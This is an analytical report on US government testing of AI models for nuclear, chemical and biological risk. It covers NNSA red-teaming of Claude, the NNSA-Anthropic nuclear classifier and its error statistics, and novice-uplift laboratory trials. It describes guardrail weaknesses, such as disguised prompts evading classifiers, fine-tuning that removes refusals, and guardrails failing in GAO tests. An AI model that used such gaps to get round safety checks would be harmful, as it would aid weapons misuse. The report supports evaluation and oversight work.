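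A laboratory that hosts a company's model must also protect it from foreign intelligence services that would like to steal it. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that less protected systems surround the classified networks and that each new partner gives an intruder another way in. It adds that a thief who wanted only the model might look like a spy after nuclear secrets, which could provoke a much stronger response. The risk of such a mistake seems smaller than the risk of a break-in, but it doesn't arise if the model stays with its developer.

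The laboratory can test a model through the developer's interface, sending questions over the internet and getting answers back as any paying customer does. It needs no special computer and can test the newest model on the day it is released. It also tests the product that the public will use, including any classifiers around the model. However, those classifiers may block a question that the model could answer. The developer can also change the model between tests, so a second team may be unable to repeat the result. Testers can't send classified questions, and the developer could infer what the government is worried about even from the unclassified ones.

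A fourth arrangement combines some features of these. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to provide models on the Pentagon's classified network through the cloud. OpenAI keeps control of the safety measures around the model, its own cleared staff remain involved, and it won't supply versions without safety training. These terms are reasonable for a customer but awkward for an evaluator, who often needs the version without safety training to find out what knowledge a model contains.

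No single arrangement is good enough for every test. A sensible laboratory would write and debug its questions on an open model, send the unclassified ones to each new closed model through the developer's interface, and bring in a closed model's weights only if it does alarmingly well.

### How big a computer?

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a model with 400 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes). The laboratory has 5,000 questions and wants ten answers to each, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The average answer is 1,500 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The laboratory's processors have 96 gigabytes (GB) of memory each and together produce 1,000 tokens a second.

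| What the laboratory needs | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 400 billion × 2 bytes | 800 GB |
| Processors | 800 ÷ 96 = 8.3, rounded up | at least 9 |
| Text to generate | 5,000 × 10 × 1,500 tokens | 75 million tokens |
| Running time | 75 million ÷ 1,000 tokens a second | about 21 hours |
| Grading by hand, at 5 minutes an answer | 50,000 × 5 minutes | about 4,170 hours |

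Nine processors is a bare minimum, because they leave only 64 GB for everything besides the weights, including the text the model is processing. A real system might have sixteen, which is still less than 1 percent of the number of superchips in Venado. The laboratory could also store each parameter in 8 bits and fit the weights on five processors, but this changes the model slightly, and the testers would have to check that its answers hadn't become worse.

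The problem is the grading time in the last row of the table. One expert would need about two years of full-time work to grade the answers the computer produced in a day, and few people are qualified to grade answers about nuclear weapons. The laboratory could have a second model grade everything and ask experts to check 1,000 answers, which would take about 83 hours. The experts would still have to write the questions, agree on the correct answers and decide how alarming a half-correct answer is.

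Getting access can also take much longer than 21 hours, as it did in the Heron example, and a bigger computer doesn't shorten the wait. For a test of this kind, DOE would do better to spend any additional money on graders, or on lawyers who can finish an access agreement before the model is ready.

Computing power matters more when the model works as an agent, using tools and taking many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. Suppose the laboratory sets 500 long tasks with ten attempts at each, and the model generates a million tokens per attempt. The same machine would take 58 days to generate those 5 billion tokens. With a supercomputer, the laboratory could run ten copies of the model on at least 90 processors and finish in under six days.

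### Tests for models that don't exist yet

The order required tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of current systems. A laboratory can't test a model before it exists, but it can prepare test questions in advance and use current models to estimate what future ones might do.

A difficult test can quickly become too easy to track progress in AI models. In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered about 39 percent correctly, compared with 65 percent for experts in the relevant subject. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that an early version of o3, the model it later took to Los Alamos, scored 87.7 percent on a selected subset of 198 questions. If DOE had built its chemistry test from questions of that difficulty for the July 2024 deadline, by December the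 test would have had little room left to measure further improvement.

The obvious remedy is to write harder questions and keep them unpublished so that they don't end up in a model's training data. DOE has an unusual advantage here because its classified questions should never have been on the internet. A model that answers them correctly is therefore probably reasoning rather than recalling the test.

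Another method is to give a current model more help than an ordinary user would. Testers can let it search documents, run calculations or work as an agent, because the next model may be able to do alone what this one can do only with help. DOE's newest testbed, Stormbreaker, uses part of this approach. CESER and Lawrence Livermore developed it as an extension of the Mjölnir testbed, for models that work with power systems, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). Users can change a model's instructions, tools or surroundings and measure the effect of each change. In a second method, "limit discovery", they make a task steadily harder until the model fails. Such a test has no fixed top score, though someone still has to think of ways to make the task harder.

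Testers can get a cheaper preview of the next model's abilities by giving the current model repeated attempts at each question. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of answering each of 20 hard questions correctly. With one attempt at each, it will get about two right, and the testers may conclude that the questions are beyond it. With ten attempts at each, it will probably get about 13 right at least once, because the chance of ten failures in a row is only 0.9^10, or 35 percent. The next model may answer those questions reliably. This method works only if the questions call for written answers, because a model that guesses at random among four choices has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

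There are also signs that a test has already reached its ceiling. Models that differ widely on other tests get nearly the same score on this one, or a plainly more capable new model scores no better than the old one. The experts may also recheck the model's remaining mistakes and find that the answer key was wrong. If 6 of 100 answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 94, and the testers could waste months waiting for it to reach 100.

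None of these methods can guarantee a good forecast. Extra tools may show where the next model will be slightly better but miss an ability that no current model has. The laboratory therefore has to repeat its tests whenever an important model appears, which makes a testbed a continuing expense.

### What DOE asked for and what it got

The order came with no money. DOE's main attempt to get some was a proposal called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), announced in May 2024. Under the proposal, the national laboratories would build AI models tailored to science, according to AIP's *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed on 16 July, ten days before the plan for section 4.1(b) was due.

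The president's budget requested $455 million. In Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024), Divyansh Kaushik, a policy specialist at a consulting firm, called this "a starting point" and thought the job would arguably take tens of billions over five years. Utility Dive reported that the Department of Energy AI Act, the Senate bill whose findings mention section 4.1(b), would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. FASST as a whole also depended on Congress for funding, according to Dabbs's *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (2024).

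Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, noted in November 2024 that FASST had no funding and that DOE was still asking the public for ideas about it.

In 2025, under Trump, Congress gave DOE $150 million for AI through 2026 in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, according to CSIS. The money was for the laboratories to build "transformational artificial intelligence models" with industry rather than to test models for hazards, and it was one-sixteenth of what the Senate bill would have authorized for a single year. DOE also announced $320 million for the Genesis Mission, its program to speed up research with AI.

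No separate appropriation for section 4.1(b) is known, so DOE presumably paid for the work out of existing budgets. The failure of FASST may have affected the hazard tests less than the size of the proposal suggests, because a laboratory could run the 5,000-question test on a small part of a computer it already had. Finding experts to grade the test within an existing budget is harder, because most of them already work full time in the weapons and nonproliferation programs.

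## Testing models for nuclear and radiological risk, and building a guardrail

Almost everyone who can judge an answer about nuclear weapon design works for the government or one of its contractors, so AI companies probably needed DOE's help more with this hazard than with any other the order lists. NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. In August 2025, NNSA and Anthropic announced a guardrail, a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

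### Why a company can't grade its own model

An engineer at an AI company can check a model's answer about weapon design against textbooks, but not against the designs the government has tested, because those are Restricted Data. Anthropic gave a similar reason for working with NNSA, saying that the information is so sensitive that it is hard for a company to evaluate the risks alone.

The Atomic Energy Act adds a legal difficulty. Information about nuclear weapons can be "born secret", meaning the law restricts it as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out never saw a classified document. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to Princeton CITP's blog post *AI “Born Secret”?*. A language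 model that combined public sources as Phillips did could conceivably produce Restricted Data too. A company that tested its model thoroughly enough to find out might end up with text that its own staff had no right to keep.

OpenAI's tests of its o1 model show how much of this risk a company can assess without the government. OpenAI (2024) described the tests in o1's system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, published on 5 December 2024. The testers used no classified information or Restricted Data, which OpenAI acknowledged limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development. Experts questioned the model in long, free-form conversations. OpenAI also gave it 87 multiple-choice questions that required expert knowledge of nuclear and radiological subjects, written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. OpenAI reported that o1 answered 70 percent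 of them correctly.

That is about 61 correct answers, and the sample is small enough that the model's true rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 60 to 80 percent. A more exact figure wouldn't have settled much, because a high score doesn't show whether the model also knows things that unclassified questions can't cover. If o1 had failed nearly every question, OpenAI could reasonably have inferred that the model knew too little to be of much use to a weapon builder. OpenAI concluded that o1, with its safeguards in place, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It warned that this judgment was limited by what it could test, and said that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with DOE.

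### Red-teaming Claude on a top-secret system

By then, NNSA had been doing that kind of work with Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors, for eight months, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* broke the news in November 2024. It reported that Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in a top-secret environment. Anthropic worked with Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, to prepare Claude for government use. NNSA's experts then looked for ways people could misuse the model, for instance to develop a weapon. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

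Anthropic and NNSA evidently continued the evaluations after the pilot. Anthropic says that NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year before work on the classifier began, and in August 2025 it described the evaluations as ongoing.

NNSA started testing Claude while DOE and Commerce were still designing their system, four months before the AI Safety Institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the pilot could not have given much early warning about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had introduced that model in June 2024, so the public had apparently been using it for months by the time the weapons experts finished. If the experts found something alarming, NNSA could only have asked Anthropic to fix a product already on sale.

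The public doesn't know whether the testers found anything, because Anthropic withheld the findings due to their sensitivity. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. Outsiders also don't know how many people tested Claude, how often it refused, or whether the newer model was more worrying than the older one. Neither Axios nor Anthropic mentions whether the testers used Restricted Data. The top-secret setting doesn't show whether they did, because Restricted Data is a separate legal category with its own access rules.

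Testers publish much more about other hazards. The AI Safety Institute tested o1 in three domains, including cyber and biology, and NIST published its methods and selected findings. NIST also named the agencies whose experts helped with the cyber and biological tests, and DOE was not among them. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test of 42 hard programming problems. The threshold for concern was solving more than half, and Anthropic reported that Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average. Readers can argue that the threshold is too high, or obtain the problems and repeat the test, but nobody outside the partnership can do either with the red-teaming of Claude 3 Sonnet.

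### What the October 2024 memorandum asked of NNSA

National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden issued on 24 October 2024, would have turned a pilot with one company into a standing service. It kept DOE in the lead on testing AI models for nuclear risk, as the agreement with Commerce had done. The White House (2024) gave DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, 120 days to "seek to develop" the ability to test rapidly and systematically how far AI models could "generate or exacerbate nuclear and radiological risks".

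The memorandum names radiological risks, which the list in section 4.1(b) left out. It also uses the word "exacerbate", and tests of whether a model makes a danger worse come closer to measuring uplift. NNSA only had to "seek" to develop its testing capability, a weaker duty than the memorandum gave the National Security Agency, which was told to develop its capability for testing cyber threats.

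Some of the tasks would have dealt with the problems in the Heron example. NNSA was to create the legal and technical means of moving a company's model onto government computers quickly and safely. It was also to build an interface for human red-teamers and a set of automated evaluations that can run on every new model, and to keep the evaluations up to date. An automated test can cover thousands of questions overnight and show where a model is unusually knowledgeable, so that the few available weapons experts can focus on those areas. NNSA was to test models in the form it received them and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that can make a model better at a subject or stop it from refusing requests.

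| Task for DOE and NNSA | Due | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid, systematic testing of models | 21 February 2025 | NNSA red-teamed Claude before and after this date, but how quickly is unknown |
| Infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, including tests with Restricted Data | 21 February 2025 | Claude ran in a top-secret environment, and use of Restricted Data is undisclosed |
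| Automated evaluations and an interface for red-teamers | 21 February 2025 | Nothing specific |
| Means of transferring models quickly and securely | 21 February 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI both put models on classified systems, OpenAI mainly for research |
| First evaluation of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | 22 April 2025 | Nothing specific |
| Assessment for the President, then one every year | 21 July 2025 | Nothing specific |

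The first deadline fell a month after Trump took office. Neither DOE nor the White House appears to have said whether NNSA met it or any of the later ones. This silence is little evidence of whether NNSA completed the yearly assessment, much of which would be classified. The assessment was to go to the President through the national security adviser, and it had to cover the findings on each model, any corrective action needed and the adequacy of the test methods.

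The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), published a day after Biden issued the memorandum, says that DOE was to lead the safety testing and systematic evaluation of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, through NNSA. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a national security web page that was still up after the change of administration, repeats this assignment almost word for word in the present tense, saying that DOE "leads" the testing. The page is good evidence that DOE still claimed the role, but not that anyone had tested a particular model.

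The 30-day limit is probably the most useful requirement on the list and the hardest to meet. The 30 days began only when NNSA had the model at the right level of classification, so they excluded the weeks of negotiation and installation that might come first. Even so, the year of red-teaming that Anthropic described was much slower than a 30-day evaluation. NNSA had a way of testing at least one company's models before the memorandum, but the faster, more automated service was either unfinished or unannounced.

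OpenAI also began working more closely with DOE. In January 2025, eight weeks after its system card had described the need for DOE's help, it agreed to install its models at Los Alamos. OpenAI said it expected the partnership to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that researchers with security clearances would advise on the safety of the laboratories' projects. It does not appear to have published the results of any nuclear evaluation that followed.

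### Turning secrets into a classifier

By the spring of 2025, NNSA's red-teamers had a year's experience talking with Claude. NNSA and Anthropic used a list and a set of invented prompts to build a guardrail from that experience without sharing classified information or users' conversations with each other.

The list contains risk indicators, signs that distinguish a possibly concerning conversation about weapons development from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. This can work because an indicator can be useful without revealing the classified information behind it. A bank, for example, can tell shop assistants to be careful when a customer tries five cards in a row, and it doesn't have to explain how its fraud department works. The method presumably loses some accuracy, though, because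 NNSA could not have listed a highly classified detail even if that detail alone would make a conversation alarming.

Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, which the company compares to an email spam filter. To test it, they used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless. A spokesperson said the company used synthetic prompts instead of real conversations to protect users' privacy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels matched what its experts expected. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the process.

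### What the test figures show

The classifier labeled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It mislabeled the other 5.2 percent of harmful prompts as harmless, a point on which Axios had to correct its story, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the test prompts were harmless, but its three figures imply a rough answer. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the overall error rate, 3.8 percent, must equal the miss rate multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful. If that share is h:

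0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

Of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and only 81 harmless.

Finding no false alarms in 81 harmless prompts is encouraging, but the true rate of false alarms could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n harmless prompts is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, because a higher rate would have made a result with no false alarms unlikely. When p is small, the bound is about 3/n. For 81 prompts, it is 3.7 percent, or one harmless prompt in 27. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1 percent, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

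These bounds apply only to conversations like the ones in the test. The harmless prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, since unrelated prompts would be too easy to classify. Most chatbot questions have nothing to do with nuclear physics, so the false alarm rate over all traffic should be far lower than the rate for nuclear engineering students.

The detection rate is better established statistically. With about 219 harmful prompts, the true figure for prompts of this kind is probably between 91 and 97 percent. The weakness is again in the prompts, because Anthropic says they were clear examples, and someone serious about a weapon has good reason to be unclear. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it measured the final figures on fresh prompts. If it reused the prompts that had guided its adjustments, the figures overstate how well the classifier works.

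### When almost everyone is innocent

Harmful conversations are rare in real use, and their rarity affects the classifier's usefulness more than a percentage point or two of accuracy does. Suppose people send a chatbot 10 million queries, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful queries and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It would catch 95 of the 100 harmful queries and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

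| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the classifier is right about 99.9 percent of all queries. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot declines to answer, it turns away one innocent user in a thousand, which a company might tolerate. If the company closes the user's account or calls the police, the same classifier would do serious harm, because nearly all the flagged users would be innocent.

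A second check can reduce the flags to a number that people can review. Suppose a slower, more thorough program reviews every flag, clears 99 percent of the false alarms, and wrongly clears 5 percent of the real ones. About 100 false alarms and 90 real ones would remain. At five minutes each, a human reviewer could read all 190 in about 16 hours, compared with about 840 hours for the original 10,095.

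Anthropic uses a similar design in its newer Constitutional Classifiers, another set of guardrails. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that uses more. Anthropic says the first classifier can raise more false alarms because its flags no longer lead directly to refusals, so its designers can set it to miss fewer harmful exchanges. The harmful queries it still misses limit the improvement, because they never reach the second classifier.

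### The classifier in live use

In August 2025 Anthropic was running the nuclear classifier as an experiment on part of Claude's traffic. The company gave no error rates from live use but described two episodes.

When news about the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons with Claude, the classifier wrongly flagged some of these conversations. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier had flagged no harmless prompts in testing, but the test included so few that later errors are unsurprising.

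In the other episode, Anthropic's red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work. They didn't know that the classifier was running, and it flagged their prompts as potentially harmful. A blind test like this is worth more than one in which the testers know about the classifier. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the red-teamers sent or whether the classifier missed any, and it gives no example of the classifier catching a real user with bad intentions.

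The miss rate in live use is very hard to measure because Anthropic would have to look for harmful conversations among those the classifier did not flag, and in the example above only one unflagged query in two million is harmful. Anthropic could estimate the rate with much less effort by planting test prompts in the traffic, as the red-teamers did by accident.

It is also unclear what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. In the trade press article *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, Salem (2025) described an approach that would block concerning conversations. Anthropic describes monitoring traffic and identifying misuse, which suggests that a user might get an answer before anyone acted on the flag. Such monitoring reduces harm only if the company acts on what it finds. Section 4.1(b) called for guardrails that reduce the risks. The best evidence of that would be the rate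 of harmful answers with and without the classifier, but Anthropic's figures measure how well the classifier labels prompts. The classifier is still the closest known thing to the nuclear guardrail that the order required, although it arrived seven months after Trump revoked the order.

Heidy Khlaaf doubts that the classifier was needed. She is a specialist in nuclear safety and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. According to the institute, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theater. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

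Khlaaf could add that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can supply. But she assumes that the danger lies in secrets, and the government thought Phillips's paper worth classifying even though he had no secret information. A classifier can also alert Anthropic to a person who wants to build a weapon, whether or not Claude could help them. NNSA could probably settle much of the disagreement by saying whether its experts ever got information from Claude that they wished the model didn't have.

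### Who else uses it

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic hoped that other developers would build similar safeguards with NNSA, and its spokesperson told FedScoop that they could do so easily. No other developer appears to have announced such a safeguard. Some may have adopted the method without announcing it, since a company has little to gain from telling attackers how it monitors for them.

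The approach doesn't work for open-weight models, because the classifier runs beside the model on the developer's computers and anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier. A guardrail for those models would have to be built into the weights, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. Even then, a determined user could train the model further.

Anthropic's work with NNSA became uncertain in early 2026. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Trump responded by directing federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

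Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the government's permission, but the classifier may become less accurate if NNSA's experts no longer see new models. Those models can do things that older ones couldn't, and without seeing them, the experts can't revise the risk indicators.

Trump's directive did not stop other agencies from testing Anthropic's models, which is different from relying on them for government work. In June 2026 an unnamed official said that US intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test its Mythos model, which found vulnerabilities in highly secure government computer systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). That test concerned cybersecurity. NNSA does not appear to have said how DOE's review ended or whether it still tests Claude for nuclear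 risk.

### Results that outsiders can't check

Secrecy leaves the public relying on NNSA and the developer, which both have an interest in good news. NNSA would like Congress to think that its testing is worth paying for, and the developer would like customers to think that its model is safe. Outsiders wouldn't know if the experts asked poor questions or gave up too early. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objected more generally to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. The problem extends beyond nuclear tests. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing new models in August 2026 but kept it confidential, and companies don't have to say whether they have taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

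DOE could reply that the answers have to be secret and that independent checkers can still review secret work. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia all have people who could repeat one another's tests. The inspector general and GAO could send auditors with clearances, and congressional committees could ask for a classified briefing. This is a good reply in principle, but there is no public sign that any of these bodies has checked the tests of Claude.

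NNSA could also publish more without helping anyone build a weapon. The names of the models, the dates, the number of questions and the share that each model refused would let outsiders judge whether the testing was serious. Verdicts are harder to publish safely. If NNSA announced that a model had given a correct and dangerous answer, it would tell would-be weapon builders which model to use. If it published only the favorable verdicts, people would soon learn to treat a missing one as a bad sign. It would improve on its present policy if it either waited to publish until the developer had fixed the problem, or published its methods for every model and its verdicts for none.

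Outsiders have a better chance of checking a guardrail, because they can try the product that everyone uses. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that GAO investigators did this with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that the guardrails failed to stop them from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks. To test nuclear guardrails this way, GAO would need investigators with the clearances to judge the answers. It would also need Anthropic's records, because if the classifier only monitors conversations, Claude's reply is the same whether or not the classifier has flagged one.

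## Testing models for chemical and biological risk

University scientists can grade many of a model's answers about chemistry and biology because much of the relevant knowledge is in textbooks and journals. RAND (2024) ran a red-team study of AI and biological attacks without using classified information or requiring clearances. DOE's agreement with Commerce is consistent with this, since DOE performs chemical and biological tests but does not lead the unclassified ones.

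Deciding what to measure is harder. Biology has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium or plutonium, according to a Los Alamos team, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. People with modest resources can get ordinary laboratory equipment, but a lack of skill often stops novices. Written questions are a poor test of skill, because a model can explain well how to ride a unicycle without making the reader able to ride one.

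Harmless and harmful uses also overlap more in chemistry and biology than in the nuclear field. NNSA could give Anthropic a list of signs that separate discussion of nuclear weapons from discussion of nuclear power. But a graduate student whose cell cultures keep dying may ask the same question as someone with bad intentions, and the correct answer would help both.

### What Homeland Security concluded

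The order required the Department of Homeland Security to report on CBRN misuse. The department finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 and published it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. DOE experts, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators contributed, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). The report deals mainly with chemistry and biology.

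Homeland Security found that developers were testing their own models in different ways and with "inconsistent access" to experts on chemical and biological threats, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office that wrote the report, told FedScoop that the companies all wanted to do a good job but weren't sure how. Her office recommended:

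- standard questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses";
- training on specific threats for evaluators and red-teamers who pass a background check or obtain a clearance;
- a standard framework under which outside organizations test models before release and hazards are reported afterwards;
- common guidance for federal agencies on what to classify.

These proposals are sensible, and common questions would at least let people compare companies' results. But FedScoop could not tell from the report what the evaluation standards would involve. A threshold for dangerous responses would also measure outputs rather than uplift.

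### Question sets, red teams and laboratory trials

Once experts have written a set of questions, a laboratory can test every new model on them in about a day. As with OpenAI's nuclear questions for o1, a very low score is reassuring but a high one is hard to interpret. Anthropic added safeguards to its most advanced model in 2025 because improved scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds. Anthropic, which called the decision precautionary, had not shown that the model provided such uplift.

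Testers can learn more by giving the questions to people, some with a model and some without. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy on written and multiple-choice biology questions over two months. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did programming tasks. Novices with a model were roughly four times as accurate as those without one, which is a large uplift, but only in answering questions.

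Expert red-teamers can find dangerous answers that prewritten questions miss. However, they know what to ask and can spot mistakes in the reply, and a novice often can't do either. Two teams of experts may also reach different verdicts on the same model.

To measure hands-on uplift in a laboratory trial, researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without a model on a harmless task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one.

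| Design | Main cost | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Experts' time to write it, then hours of computing for each model | Whether a model knows too little to matter, and how models compare | Whether anyone can act on the answers |
| Expert red-teaming | Days or weeks of specialists' time for each model | Unexpected dangerous answers and ways around safeguards | Whether a novice would get the same help |
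| Novices answering questions | Weeks or months, with dozens of people | How much a model improves a novice's answers | Hands-on skill |
| Laboratory trial | Months, a staffed laboratory and often hundreds of people | Whether novices complete more real work with a model | Newer models, and attackers who are more skilled or determined than the participants |

### The Los Alamos experiment

On 10 July 2024, sixteen days before DOE's plan was due, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced that they would evaluate models in a working biology laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said the evaluations would support the order. Los Alamos had also set up an AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group to study the benefits and risks of AI tools.

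In earlier tests, GPT-4 gave people mild uplift on written tasks related to biological threats. OpenAI (2024) explained that such tests leave out a lot, because describing a laboratory measurement is much easier than performing it on real samples. The partners planned to use GPT-4o, which accepts speech and images, so that a participant could point a camera at the bench and ask what had gone wrong. OpenAI said that both experts and novices would take part, using safe tasks as stand-ins for more worrying ones.

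Seventeen months later, Los Alamos published the results of a much smaller experiment. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten of the laboratory's employees who had never worked in a wet lab, where people handle liquids and living material. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1. Their task was to get harmless bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task took about three days, and each person had two attempts.

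| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Instruments confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The o1 group did better on every measure, but only ten people took part. Five of them got a confirmed product. If o1 had made no difference to who succeeded, dividing the ten at random would still have put three or more of those five in the o1 group half the time. For the first attempt, a result at least as favorable to o1 would occur by chance about 26 percent of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any gap.

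The researchers describe the result as consistent with uplift and say the pilot was too small for statistical significance. Los Alamos National Laboratory had been less careful in its newsletter five months earlier, writing that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The published results include no expert participants, although OpenAI had said there would be some.

The pilot was more useful for what the team learned about running such a test. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech, the model kept telling participants to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Participants also found the video and speech distracting, so the team switched to o1 and text. The red button error then seemed to stop, but o1's answers were often so long that reading them slowed participants down.

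The team's idea for a guardrail, prompted by these problems, was that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, since novices seem to need help with that step. This might work, but it would mostly inconvenience students and technicians, who are presumably most of the people asking how to use a centrifuge. Los Alamos does not appear to have built or tested the guardrail.

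The laboratory paid for the pilot from its own research budget, and OpenAI provided access to the models.

### What a full trial takes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial fifteen times as large. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts. Their funders were a philanthropic foundation, a biosecurity funder and the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body. DOE is not among the funders or the institutions they thank.

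The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 novices, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so they could not mask the models' capabilities. Participants had to find their own methods and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before delivering them, so the staff grading the work didn't know who had used a model.

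The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these tasks approximate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent).

The trial does not show that the models were useless, because with nine successes in total it could not have detected a moderate effect. Its 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. The team had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to succeed, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a difference that large.

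With a true success rate of 6.6 percent, a trial needs many more people. Suppose the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a model that doubles the rate to 13.2 percent, using the usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of people in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.132:

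n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.00436 ≈ 317

The researchers would need about 320 people in each group, or 640 in all. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement and would lower the number to about 250 in each group.

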